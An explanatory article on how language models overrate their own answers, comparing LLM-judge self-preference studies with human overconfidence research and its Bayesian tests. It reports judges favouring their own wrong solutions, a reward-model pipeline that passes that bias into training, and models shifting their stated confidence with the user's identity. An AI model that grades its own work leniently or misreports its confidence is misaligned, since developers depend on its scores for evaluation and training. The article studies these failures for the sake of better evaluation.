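# When an AI model rates itself too highly: telling rational belief from bias

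## What self-overrating is and what would justify it

A language model overrates itself when it rates its own answers, skills or chances of success as better than they are. This matters because developers use models to grade other models' work and to supply the scores used in training. Self-overrating is also harder to diagnose than it seems, because a reasoner with limited information can overrate itself without making any mistake in its reasoning.

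In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model from Alibaba, solve 500 maths problems and then compare its solutions with those of seven other models. The prompt did not identify which solution was Qwen's. When Qwen's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen picked its own about 86% of the time, averaged over the seven models.

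In the same experiment, however, Qwen was right about 97% of the time when it picked its own answer, across all comparisons with exactly one correct answer. Trusting its own work usually led it to the correct answer, and the 86% comes from looking only at the cases where that trust failed. To judge whether Qwen reasoned badly, we would need to know whether anything it could see or work out distinguished those cases from the rest, and whether it would have accepted the same wrong answer from another model.

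### Three kinds of overconfidence

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) point out in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* that researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things.

Overestimation means believing that one's performance is better than it is. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, ten questions at a time and asked it to estimate how many it had answered correctly. On expert-level physics it got 24% right, and its estimates missed its actual score by 65 percentage points on average. Underestimates could account for at most 24 of those points, so most of the gap must come from overestimates.

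Overplacement means believing that one ranks higher among others than one actually does. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), five models answered reading-comprehension questions and then judged their own answers against the others'. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons but won 66% according to the answer key. The weaker models in the group underrated themselves.

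Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, which on average stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. Those figures also imply too high an expected test score, so this measure overlaps with overestimation. A purer case of overprecision would be a forecaster whose "90% certain" ranges contain the truth only half the time.

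The three don't always occur together. A model that scores 4 out of 10 but estimates its own score at 6 and its rivals' scores at 8 overestimates itself. If the rivals also scored 4, it underplaces itself too.

### Judges, reward models and how to read confidence

Much of the evidence comes from LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers to a question. Developers use them because human grading is slow and costly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. In direct assessment, it scores a single answer on a scale. With a rubric, it decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. The order of the answers can affect a judge's choice, so Chen and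 colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, and recorded a tie when the judge picked a different winner each time.

Developers use reward models to train other models on this kind of judgement. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and a training procedure then adjusts a second model so that its answers score higher. Developers commonly fit the reward model to pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In the usual formula, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the probability that A is better is 1/(1 + e^−d). Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a three-point lead means about 95%. An LLM judge can also provide the scores, and training then passes any undeserved favour it gives its own answers on to the second model.

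A model's belief means only the probability that best fits its outputs and choices, and researchers can estimate this in several ways. They can ask the model for a number. They can also look at the probabilities it assigns to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use the probability that a judge votes for its own answer, whereas Chen and colleagues in their main experiments recorded only which verdict label scored highest. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* averages the possible marks from one to five, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge with 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 gives a mark of 3.6. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree.

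Researchers can also infer people's beliefs from the bets they choose. Benoît and colleagues let people bet $10 either on finishing in the top half on a quiz or on a draw with a 50% chance of winning. If someone cares only about the money, choosing the quiz bet shows that they think they have at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top half.

These readings can disagree widely. When Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on expert-level physics, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 47 points, and its token probabilities differed from its accuracy by about 26. When it had to predict its score without answering the questions in the same prompt, the difference was 17 points.

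### Bayes' rule, calibration and discrimination

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Before it looks at any particular answer, it should put 70% on being right. That is its prior. It then rechecks each answer, and the result of the recheck is its signal. The recheck is imperfect: it comes back clean for 63 of the 70 right answers (90%) and for 15 of the 30 wrong ones (50%). Bayes' rule combines the two into the belief the model should hold after a clean recheck:

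P(right | clean) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.78 ≈ 81%

After a recheck that finds a fault, the same calculation gives 0.07 / 0.22, or about 32%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The invented model is perfectly calibrated. Of the 78 answers that had a clean recheck, 63 (81%) were right. The common summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by bin size. For the invented model, this error is zero.

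Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented model scores 0.70. If it had said 70% every time, it would still be calibrated, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5. A model can also overrate itself badly and still tend to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. If the invented model had said 99% after a clean recheck and 90% after a bad one, its AUROC would still be 0.70, but it would have claimed 97% on average while getting 70% right.

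### Wrong and unjustified

The invented model is 81% sure of each of the 15 wrong answers that had a clean recheck, yet it has made no error of reasoning. If it must choose between its own answer and a rival's, knows that exactly one is right, and has no other evidence, it will choose its own in those 15 cases, which are half of all its failures. Without the recheck, it would choose its own in all 30. An experimenter who looked only at the failures would find that the model chose its own answer 50% or 100% of the time, and might call either result bias.

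A belief is wrong if it doesn't match the facts, but it is unjustified only if the available information supported a different belief. Benoît and colleagues apply this distinction to data by calling results rationalizable if they could come from a population that starts from a correct shared prior and updates by Bayes' rule. Results that look overconfident but are rationalizable show only apparent overconfidence. By this standard, well over half of all drivers can rank themselves above the median without making an error in reasoning.

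### Four sources of overrating

A model can rate itself too highly by reasoning soundly from limited information, as with the 81%. In a model acting as a judge, this can take the form of agreeing with its own answer. Mahbub and Feng argue that a judge may favour its own answer because the answer states what the judge believes, and that removing this preference entirely would mean separating its verdicts from its beliefs. The judge may still have reached its belief in the answer through unsound reasoning, such as an arithmetic error.

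Slips of that sort belong with noise and poor processing unrelated to the self. Roytburg and colleagues compare a judge to a student who cannot solve a problem and so cannot pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test either. They retested Qwen2.5-72B on maths, replacing its wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Qwen gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54% and the substitutes about 34%, so about 34 of the 54 points did not depend on who wrote the answer. The test covered only 20 questions. Noise in stated confidence can also look like overconfidence on hard questions, because of regression toward the average.

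Taste can produce the same pattern. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that models may prefer familiar text, or may consider a certain style good and so write in it. A model with such a taste would also favour other writers' text in that style.

Self-directed bias is giving one's own output more credit than the evidence supports because it is one's own. A high mark for one's own work isn't enough to show this bias, because some judges are lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore compare a judge's errors on its own work with its errors on the work of unrelated models. GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as judge marked 128 of them (38%) as passed. For unrelated models' code, the rate was about 2%. Part of that twentyfold gap arises because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Among solutions of similar difficulty, the ratio of the two rates was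 between 7 and 15 in three difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. General leniency can't explain this, but GPT-5 may have misread a problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

To exclude that, a study has to keep the text fixed and change only its supposed author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a common list and then rate one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own choices once the analysis adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, whoever had made it.

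The "own" label could count as evidence, since a model with a good record has reason to expect good work from itself. This defense is weaker for Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which marked their own selections well below the others' when they judged blind but still gave higher marks under the "own" label.

A report can also differ from the belief behind it. Benoît and colleagues note that people who rate themselves may want to look competent or modest. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the models' stated confidence rose or fell to match, while their accuracy stayed much the same. *User awareness in frontier models* finds that Claude's confidence drops by five percentage points when the user is Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. The user's identity has no obvious bearing on whether an answer is correct, so such a shift is more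 likely to be a change in the report than in the belief, although confidence figures alone cannot prove it.

### What counts as a model's information

To work out what a rational reasoner would have believed, we need to specify what information it had. A language model has its context, the text in front of it, including any answers it must compare. It also has its weights, the numbers set during training that store whatever the model retains. Training data count only through their effect on the weights. If a fact appeared once in the data and no prompt can elicit it, the model doesn't know it. A model that judges its own answer in a fresh prompt has no memory of writing it and has to infer authorship from the text, if it can.

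In maths, the problem itself determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would never back a wrong solution. No real reasoner meets that standard, so it is fairer to compare the model's judgement with what it could have worked out with the effort it was allowed. In the opening experiment, Qwen had to reply with a single label. When Chen and colleagues let judges reason step by step first, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative, picked its own wrong answers fell from 57% to 19%. That model could work out much of the missing information by reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell only from 71% to 56%.

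It is harder to say whether overrating is rational when it comes from the model's weights. Suppose training has left the invented model expecting to be right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. One view is that 90% is its prior. All of a model's starting beliefs come from training, and Bayes' rule governs only how a reasoner updates them. If a recheck finds a fault, this model should fall to 64%, where a model that started at 70% would fall to 32%. If it does, it is updating correctly even though it overrates itself.

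Benoît and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the shared prior to be correct. Without that requirement, almost any self-rating could pass the test if the prior were high enough. By this standard, the inflated 90% is an error even if training produced it.

It is also unclear whether a trained disposition is a belief at all. Evidence changes a prior by the amount Bayes' rule specifies, but it may not change a habit of adding half a point to anything labelled as one's own. One way to tell the two apart is to show the model its own record and see whether its ratings come down.

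Even under the strict standard, people can disagree about whether a single model overrates itself, because the correct prior depends on the class of questions. A model that correctly answers 95% of school problems and 20% of olympiad problems has a different correct prior for each kind and for each mixture of the two. If the model can't tell which mixture it faces, the same self-rating may meet the standard on one test and fail it on another.

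## Drivers who rank themselves above the median

Much of the case that people are overconfident goes back to a survey of drivers that the psychologist Ola Svenson published in 1981. Svenson asked groups of people in Sweden and the United States to compare their driving with that of everyone else in the room. Some groups were asked about safety and others about skill, and each person had to say which tenth of the group they belonged in. For safety, 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes put themselves in the top half. For skill, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes did (figures reprinted in Jin and Okui, 2018, *Testing for Overconfidence Statistically*).

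Koppel, Andersson and colleagues repeated the survey online with 1,203 American drivers and found the same pattern (*We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, 2023). Over 90% of those who answered on a percentile scale ranked themselves above the median for safety.

Only half of a group can be in its top half, so when more than half of drivers placed themselves there, many researchers concluded that some had misjudged themselves. In *Overconfidence?* (2007), Benoît and Dubra accept the data but argue that the drivers may only appear overconfident.

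Their argument does not depend on confusing the median with the mean. Most drivers can be safer than the mean driver, because a few drivers have most of the accidents. Elvik (2013), in *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?*, gives data sets in which 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean. But Svenson asked about the median, and at most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

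### How 60% can expect to be better than average

Benoît and Dubra imagine three equally common types of driver. In a given period, a low-skilled driver has an accident with probability 4/5, a medium-skilled driver with probability 2/5, and a high-skilled driver never. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows their own type. With 150 drivers, the period turns out like this on average:

| Skill | Drivers | Had an accident | Had no accident |
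|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Medium | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 90 |

A driver who has had no accident is one of the 90 in the last column, 50 of whom are highly skilled. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(high | no accident) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

This driver has a 1/3 chance of being medium-skilled and a 1/9 chance of being low-skilled, and therefore a better than even chance of being in the top third. The driver's expected accident risk is 2/9, or 22%, compared with an average of 40% for all drivers. On either measure, the driver should answer "better than average", and 90 of the 150 drivers (60%) are in this position.

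Forty of those 90 are not in the top third. Their mistakes are offset by those of the 20 medium-skilled drivers who had an accident and now think they are probably low-skilled. Across all 150 drivers, the average belief in being highly skilled is 60% × 5/9 + 40% × 0 = 1/3, which equals the share who are highly skilled.

The 60% figure depends on the accident rates in the example and would be higher if accidents were rarer. Cheung and Johnstone (2017), in *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, suppose that half of all drivers are good and never have accidents, while 20% of the bad ones do. Then 90% of drivers have a clean record, and each of them should assign a probability of 5/9 to being good. Benoît and Dubra prove that any share of people short of 100% can rationally rank themselves above the median. The evidence behind those rankings can be as ordinary as a pass/fail test that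 better people are more likely to pass.

The argument requires that people be unsure how good they are. If everyone knew their exact skill, no more than half could rationally claim to be above the median. People tend to rank themselves below average on difficult tasks, and Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that this is also consistent with correct updating.

### The "twice as confident" limit

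Svenson's subjects each placed themselves in a tenth of the group, which is more informative than only claiming to be above the median. But to interpret their answers, we have to know what people mean when they choose a tenth. Benoît and Dubra give the example of a woman who is unsure of her reaction time. She could sensibly answer with the seventh tenth of the population, which is the median of her beliefs, the sixth, which is the mean, or the eighth, which is the single most likely value.

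Suppose each person reports the median of their beliefs about their own rank. Anyone who chooses the top tenth then believes they have at least a 50% chance of being in it. If people's beliefs are rational and rest on a correct prior, at least half of those who choose the top tenth will belong there. Only ten people in a group of 100 can be in the top tenth, so at most 20 can choose it. By the same argument, the number who choose any top group can be at most twice the number who belong in it, so at most 40 can choose the top two tenths, 60 the top three and 80 the top four.

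The table compares this limit with Svenson's four groups and with the drivers in Koppel and colleagues' replication who used Svenson's scale. All figures are percentages.

| Claimed place | Limit | US safety | US skill | Sweden safety | Sweden skill | Replication, safety | Replication, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 20 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| Top 20% | 40 | 60.0 | 46.3 | 22.8 | 15.5 | 46.5 | 34.5 |
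| Top 30% | 60 | 82.5 | 58.5 | 51.4 | 39.9 | 70.7 | 60.7 |
| Top 40% | 80 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 86.0 | 76.7 |

The Swedes are within the limit on both skill and safety in every row. The Americans exceed it on safety in every row and on skill in two, but the skill group was small. In that group, 19 of 41 people placed themselves in the top 20%, and the limit would be 16. When Jin and Okui tested all the limits together, allowing for chance, only the American safety answers exceeded them (p between 0.015 and 0.03, depending on the version of the test).

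The replication had about 400 drivers per question on this scale, so chance is unlikely to explain its safety figures. But Koppel and colleagues asked paid online workers to compare themselves with all the drivers in their state. If 36% of those workers were truly among the safest 30% in their states, 70.7% of them could place themselves there without exceeding the limit. A better-than-typical sample cannot explain the answers of Svenson's American subjects, who compared themselves with the others in the room.

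If people report means, there is no limit to how many can rationally rank themselves near the top. In an invented population of 1,000 drivers, five have a skill of 0, 990 have a skill of 50 and five have a skill of 100. Each driver learns only whether they are one of the five worst. The 995 who are not each have an expected skill of 50.25, so 99.5% of the population can correctly say that their expected skill is higher than the actual skill of 99.5% of the population. Svenson's American safety data show true overconfidence only if people were reporting something like a median, and nobody asked them what they were reporting.

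Even for medians, the doubling limit is loose, because it places no conditions on the evidence people receive. Benoît and Dubra show that if better drivers must also be more likely to get good news, a rational population cannot split almost evenly between the top two quarters, a result the doubling limit alone would not rule out.

### Three tests for true overconfidence

Benoît and colleagues avoid the question of what a ranking means by finding out how likely people think they are to rank in a certain group. Their tests check whether the answers are rationalizable, with the true spread of skill in the population as the shared prior. They only number the tests, so the names below are descriptions of what each one uses.

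**The headcount test.** Suppose a fraction x of a population believe that they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, where q is larger than y. If those beliefs are rational, at least a fraction q of the people who hold them will be in the top y, on average. These people alone then take up at least qx of the places, and there are only y places to fill. So:

qx ≤ y

With q at 50% and y at 30%, x can be at most 60%. The condition is also sufficient, because whenever it holds, a rational population could produce the same data. In that population, a fraction x gets good news, enough of them belong in the top y to justify a belief of q, and everyone else gets bad news. A stricter test would therefore require more data.

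**The hit-rate test.** If researchers also know how people actually ranked, they can count the fraction x̃ of the population who both hold the belief and are in the top y. The same reasoning gives:

qx ≤ x̃

In other words, at least half of the people who give themselves a 50% chance or better must succeed. Since x̃ cannot exceed y, data that pass this test also pass the headcount test.

**The average test.** If each of n people states a probability r of being in the top y, then in a rational population:

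(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n = y

Before seeing any evidence, everyone should assign probability y to being in the top fraction y. Evidence raises some people's beliefs and lowers others', but under Bayes' rule the average should still be y. The imaginary drivers pass this test because their beliefs about being in the top third average 1/3. This test is also stricter than the headcount test, but data can pass it and fail the hit-rate test, or the reverse. Clearly failing any of the three tests is enough to reject the rational model.

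### A betting experiment with 129 people

Benoît and colleagues recruited people through Carnegie Mellon University for a quiz of 20 maths and logic puzzles. They wanted data that would show apparent overconfidence, so they made the quiz easy and advertised it as "Test yourself". After seeing sample questions, each person made three choices between a $10 bet on their own score and a $10 lottery with known odds.

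| Bet on own score | Odds of the lottery | Chose own score | Headcount limit | Succeeded, of those who chose it | Hit rate required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | 100% | not reported | 50% |
| Top half | 60% | 64.3% | 83.3% | 54.9% | 60% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 51.9% | 60% | 32.8% | 50% |

The 74% in the first row is the usual better-than-average effect. It is not evidence for or against these people's rationality, because rational beliefs could produce any share up to 100%. Of those who chose to bet on a top-half score over a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, 22% switched to the lottery when its chance rose to 60%, so they were not very sure of themselves.

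All the headcounts are within their limits. *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008), an earlier account of the same experiment, relied on the headcount test and reported no evidence that the subjects were overconfident.

The hit rates changed that verdict. Of the 67 people who bet on finishing in the top 30%, only 22 did. About 20 would have done so if the 67 had been chosen at random, so their belief that they stood out had almost no predictive value. Benoît and colleagues calculate that even the rational population most likely to produce such a shortfall would do so less than 1% of the time. The shortfall in the middle row is much weaker evidence, because a rational population would produce one that large about 17% of the time.

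Benoît and colleagues also told some subjects that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligence predicts income, health and long life. If people overrate themselves because they want to be good at something, this should have made the subjects bet on themselves more. It had no effect on the bets, but it lowered scores from 18 to 16.6 out of 20.

### Stated chances from 74 students

In a second experiment, 74 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of finishing in the top half on a similar 20-question quiz. To reward honest answers, the experimenters had a computer draw a random percentage. If the student's stated chance was higher than that percentage, the student won $10 for finishing in the top half. Otherwise, the student got a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of paying $10.

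Under this rule, a student does best by stating the chance she believes she has. Suppose she believes it is 60%. If she states 80% and the computer draws 70%, she has to rely on her 60% chance when she could have had a 70% lottery. If she states 40% and the computer draws 50%, she gets a 50% lottery when she could have relied on her 60% chance.

The average stated chance of making the top half was 67.2%. It should have been 50%, or just under 52% if students rounded up, since the menu offered only even numbers. The gap is about seven times its standard error, so the data fail the average test. As in the betting experiment, they pass every headcount test, but they fail six of the sixteen hit-rate tests at the 5% level. For example, 35% of the students gave themselves at least an 80% chance, which passes the headcount test because up to 62% of a rational population could do so. But only 58%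 of those students made the top half, and at least 80% should have, so the data fail the hit-rate test.

The results for the practice quiz show where the excess came from:

| Practice score (out of 5) | Students | Average stated chance | Finished in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

Students with a perfect practice score were right about themselves on average. Those who missed one or two questions had a much lower chance of success but stated almost the same figure. In the terms of prior and signal, they had received worse news and hardly reacted to it. (Seven students scored two or less, too few to say anything about.)

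### Liking to bet on oneself, and other caveats

These tests reject several assumptions taken together, and bad self-assessment is only one possible reason for the rejection. Benoît and colleagues write in their published abstract that the data rule out a rational population "who care only about money". People may also enjoy betting on themselves or like to look confident, and exaggerating cost them little. A student who overstated her chance by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, and a comparable exaggeration in the betting experiment cost $3.

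Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured how much a liking for betting on oneself inflates reported beliefs. They ran the random-percentage method again and compared it with a new method in which people in effect chose between betting on themselves in one task and betting on themselves in another. Because both options were bets on themselves, this liking could not affect the answer. Under the old method, people reported beliefs 18% higher than their true ones. Motives other than money accounted for at least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence. With the new method, the average stated chance of placing in the top half was 54%, still significantly above 50%.

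If the same share applied to the 74 students, at least 12 of their 17 excess points would reflect what they liked to bet on rather than what they believed. This is a rough estimate because the share comes from a different group, but it suggests that the true overconfidence in the 67.2% figure is small.

The payment rule may also have confused some students into thinking that a higher number would get them a better lottery. Benoît and colleagues checked for this by comparing the two experiments. In the betting experiment, 74% preferred betting on their own score to an even lottery, and 73% of the students stated a chance above 50%. The students' harder method therefore does not seem to have inflated answers much compared with the simple bets.

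Another difficulty is that people who do well on sample questions can't tell whether they are good or the quiz is easy. If the quiz is easier than they had reason to expect, they will give themselves too much credit even when they update correctly. Benoît and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people how others had scored. In the betting experiment, half the subjects saw a histogram of earlier scores, and it made no difference to their choices.

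A quiz may also be a bad measure of the skill people think it measures. Suppose 40% of a group rationally believe that they have an even chance of being in the top 30% for logical ability, but the quiz scores are arbitrary. Then only 30% of them will finish in the top 30%, and the data will fail the hit-rate test although nobody has overrated their own logic. The betting experiment was vulnerable to this problem because its quiz was so easy. Of the 129 people, 54 scored 19 or 20 out of 20, and Benoît and colleagues had to assume that the last places in the top 30% were drawn at random among those who scored 19. Some of the 45 people who bet on a top-30% place and missed it may have done so because of a single mistake or a tie.

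In that case, the researcher may even be the one making the mistake. People might know that some quizzes measure skill better than others, and hold beliefs that are right on average across all quizzes. They would still look overconfident if the researcher tested them on one unusual quiz.

### What other proper tests found

Few other experiments could have detected true overconfidence, and their results differ. In *True Overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked people to state the probability that they held each possible position in the population. They found considerable overplacement, both in the group as a whole and at the individual level. Their payment rule was hard to understand, so the second caveat above also applies to their results.

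Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, studied 1,016 trainee truck drivers, who took an IQ test and a numeracy test and guessed which fifth of their group they would be in. A correct guess earned $2, so the best choice was the most likely fifth. If people choose this way rationally, then among those who name a given fifth, more must belong to it than to any other. The truckers' answers broke this rule. Of those who scored above the median for wanting to influence others, 55% put themselves in the top fifth for IQ, compared with 33% of the rest, although 20% of each group belonged there. Burks and colleagues conclude that much of the overconfidence arises when people tell others how good they are.

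Clark and Friesen, and Moore and Healy in *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), ran experiments that in effect used the average test. Benoît and colleagues read the results as showing no general overplacement. Moore and Healy's subjects tended to overplace themselves on easy tasks and underplace themselves on hard ones.

Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Cheung and Johnstone had 120 people add two-digit numbers in a timed task. They inferred people's beliefs about their rank from how they invested their earnings when the return depended partly on finishing in the top half of a group of four. People who had learned only their own score in a trial round were overconfident on average. Those who had also learned their rank were not overconfident on average, though some were still too confident and others not confident enough. A raw score is weak evidence about rank for someone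 who doesn't know how the others did.

On balance, the human evidence supports some true overplacement on easy tasks when people know little about their rivals, but much less than Svenson's percentages suggest.

### One model, many tasks

The three tests work for AI models as well as people, because they require only a set of cases, an outcome that occurs in a known share of them, and a probability for each case. With AI, the cases can be one model's many tasks or many models that each receive a rank.

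With one model, the outcome can be success, and y is the model's true success rate. The invented model from earlier gets 70 of 100 questions right and is 81% sure of the 78 answers that had a clean recheck. It passes the headcount test because 81% times 78% is 63%, which is under 70%. It passes the hit-rate test, which requires 63 of those 78 answers to be right, because 63 are. Its average confidence is 70%, so it also passes the average test. If its stated confidence had been at least 90% for every answer, it would fail even the headcount test, which doesn't require knowing which answers were right.

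For a single model, the average test checks whether mean confidence equals accuracy, and the hit-rate test is a one-sided check of calibration. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested fail the average test by nine points. Whether that makes them irrational depends on two assumptions.

One is that the prior is correct, meaning that a rational model starts out knowing its success rate on this kind of task. The other is that the tasks are representative of that kind. A benchmark built from questions that earlier models got wrong is a biased sample, like the unusual quiz. A model should lower its confidence if it can recognise such a benchmark, but otherwise it has no reason to.

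Selecting cases by their outcome is even worse. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% rate of choosing its own answer comes from comparisons where that answer was wrong, so its success rate when it did so is zero by construction, and any confidence would fail the average test. Over all the comparisons with exactly one right answer, Qwen passes the hit-rate test comfortably, because choosing between two answers implies only a belief of at least 50%, and Qwen was right far more often than that when it chose its own.

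### Ten models and three top places

When the cases are different models, each has to estimate its rank, which requires information about the others. Benoît and colleagues illustrate the headcount limit with ten people about to take a maths test, and the example also applies to ten models.

Suppose developers trained six of the ten models to reason at length before answering, but not the other four. Everyone knows this, and it is certain that the top three will come from the six, but nothing distinguishes the six from each other. Each of the six should then estimate its chance of a top-three place at 50%, and each of the other four should estimate its chance at zero. So six of the ten models can rationally give themselves an even chance, although there are only three places.

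The table shows this case and three that differ from it. In each, y is 30% and x is 60%, which is the six reasoning models' share.

| Stated chances | Top three finishers | Headcount test | Hit-rate test | Average test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six say 50%, four say 0% | Three of the six | Pass (30% ≤ 30%) | Pass (30% ≤ 30%) | Pass (30%) |
| Six say 70%, four say 0% | Three of the six | Fail (42% > 30%) | Fail (42% > 30%) | Fail (42%) |
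| Six say 50%, four say 25% | Three of the six | Pass (30% ≤ 30%) | Pass (30% ≤ 30%) | Fail (40%) |
| Six say 50%, four say 0% | One of the six, two of the four | Pass (30% ≤ 30%) | Fail (30% > 10%) | Pass (30%) |

In the third row, the four weak models overrate themselves, but not enough for any of them to state a chance above 30%, so only the average test detects the error. In the last row, the six models overrate themselves and the four underrate themselves. These errors cancel in the average, so only the hit rate shows them.

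The assumptions matter more here than they did for people in a room. Suppose each of the six knows about its own reasoning training, but its training data end before the other five were released. It expects nine weaker rivals and gives itself nearly a 100% chance. If all six do this, the headcount is about 60%, which clearly fails the limit of 30%. Yet each model drew the right conclusion from outdated information about its rivals. Benoît and colleagues' standard counts this as an error, because the prior is wrong. The error is also partly one of reasoning, since a more careful model would have allowed for newer rivals it had never heard of. Telling the models who their rivals are and how they have scored before would show how much of the overplacement comes from missing information.

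Representative tasks also matter. If the test consisted mostly of looking up facts, long reasoning might not help, and all ten could be equally likely to finish in the top three. On average, 1.8 of the six would then do so, fewer than the three that the hit-rate test requires. The six would have been wrong about the test, but not necessarily about their own ability to reason.

Ten models are also very few for tests that concern averages over large populations. Benoît and Dubra note that rational members of a small population can produce more extreme data. Ranking the same ten models on twenty benchmarks helps less than it might seem to, because the same models tend to do well on all of them. Models that share training data or a developer may also share their misjudgements, so the ten may amount to fewer than ten independent cases. Failing a test would show only that the group as a whole overrates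 itself. Identifying which models do so requires each model's record over many tasks.

People's preference for betting on themselves also has a counterpart in AI models. A model has no money at stake when it states its chance of success, and training may have taught it to sound sure. The remedy that Benoît and colleagues used for people could be adapted by having the model choose between two of its own tasks, one with a known success rate. Both options are bets on the model, so a habit of favouring itself can't decide the choice.

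## Confidence on hard and easy questions

People tend to overestimate how well they did on hard tests and underestimate how well they did on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy measured it in the experiment behind *The trouble with overconfidence*, in which 82 students each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. Six quizzes were easy, six medium and six hard, in mixed order. Before each quiz, the students predicted their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They revised both predictions after taking the quiz but before seeing the answers, and accurate predictions earned them more money. Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, give the averages:

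| Quiz | Own score, predicted before | Own score, estimated after | Actual score | Other person's score, estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.16 | 8.64 | 8.86 | 8.26 |
| Medium | 5.30 | 5.93 | 5.92 | 6.15 |
| Hard | 5.63 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 2.95 |

After the hard quizzes, students thought they had twice as many right answers as they really had (overestimation), but also thought they had done worse than other people (underplacement).

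### Why a sound estimate misses in both directions

Moore and Healy explain both errors with Bayes' rule. Someone who has just finished a test has a prior, which is the score they expected, and a signal, which is their impression of how it went. The impression is right on average but noisy. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the prior when the impression is noisier.

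Suppose someone expects to score 50 out of 100 on a test, but after taking it has the impression that they scored 20. If the expectation and the impression are equally reliable, their best estimate is 35. With an impression of 80, it would be 65. Since impressions are right on average, people who really scored 20 on a hard test will estimate 35 on average, 15 points too high, while people who really scored 80 on an easy test will estimate 65 on average, 15 points too low.

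In general, with w as the weight on the prior:

estimate = w × prior + (1 − w) × impression, where w = v_E / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

Here v_E is the variance of the error in the impression, v_S is how much tests vary in difficulty, and v_L is how much people vary in skill and luck on the same test. In the example, v_E equals the other two combined, so w is one half. (The formula printed in *The trouble with overconfidence* has v_L + v_E on top. This seems to be a slip, because it would have people doubt an impression that they knew to be free of error.)

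*[Link] Bayesian Overconfidence*, a forum post about the theory, objects that a perfectly rational agent should be able to correct for overconfidence its own method produces. But the agent could do this only if it knew that the test was hard. Among everyone with an impression of 20, the average true score is 35, because some of them did better than they think. People who lowered their estimate to 20 would therefore be too pessimistic on average. The estimate of 35 looks biased only to a researcher who knows the true scores and groups people by them. Because of regression toward the mean, the best guess from a noisy measure is less extreme than the measure itself, and so on average less extreme than the truth.

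The students' estimates fell between their priors and their actual scores, as the theory predicts, but they may not have been as good as they could have been. Every block of three quizzes contained one of each difficulty, so after a few rounds a student had reason to expect some very hard quizzes and to trust the impression that one had gone very badly. Yet the errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. Moore and Healy claim only that people's estimates usually land between the prior and the evidence, not that people follow Bayes' rule exactly. Their theory also does not explain why the students were overprecise, with 90% ranges that contained the true score only 73% of the time.

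### Estimates of other people

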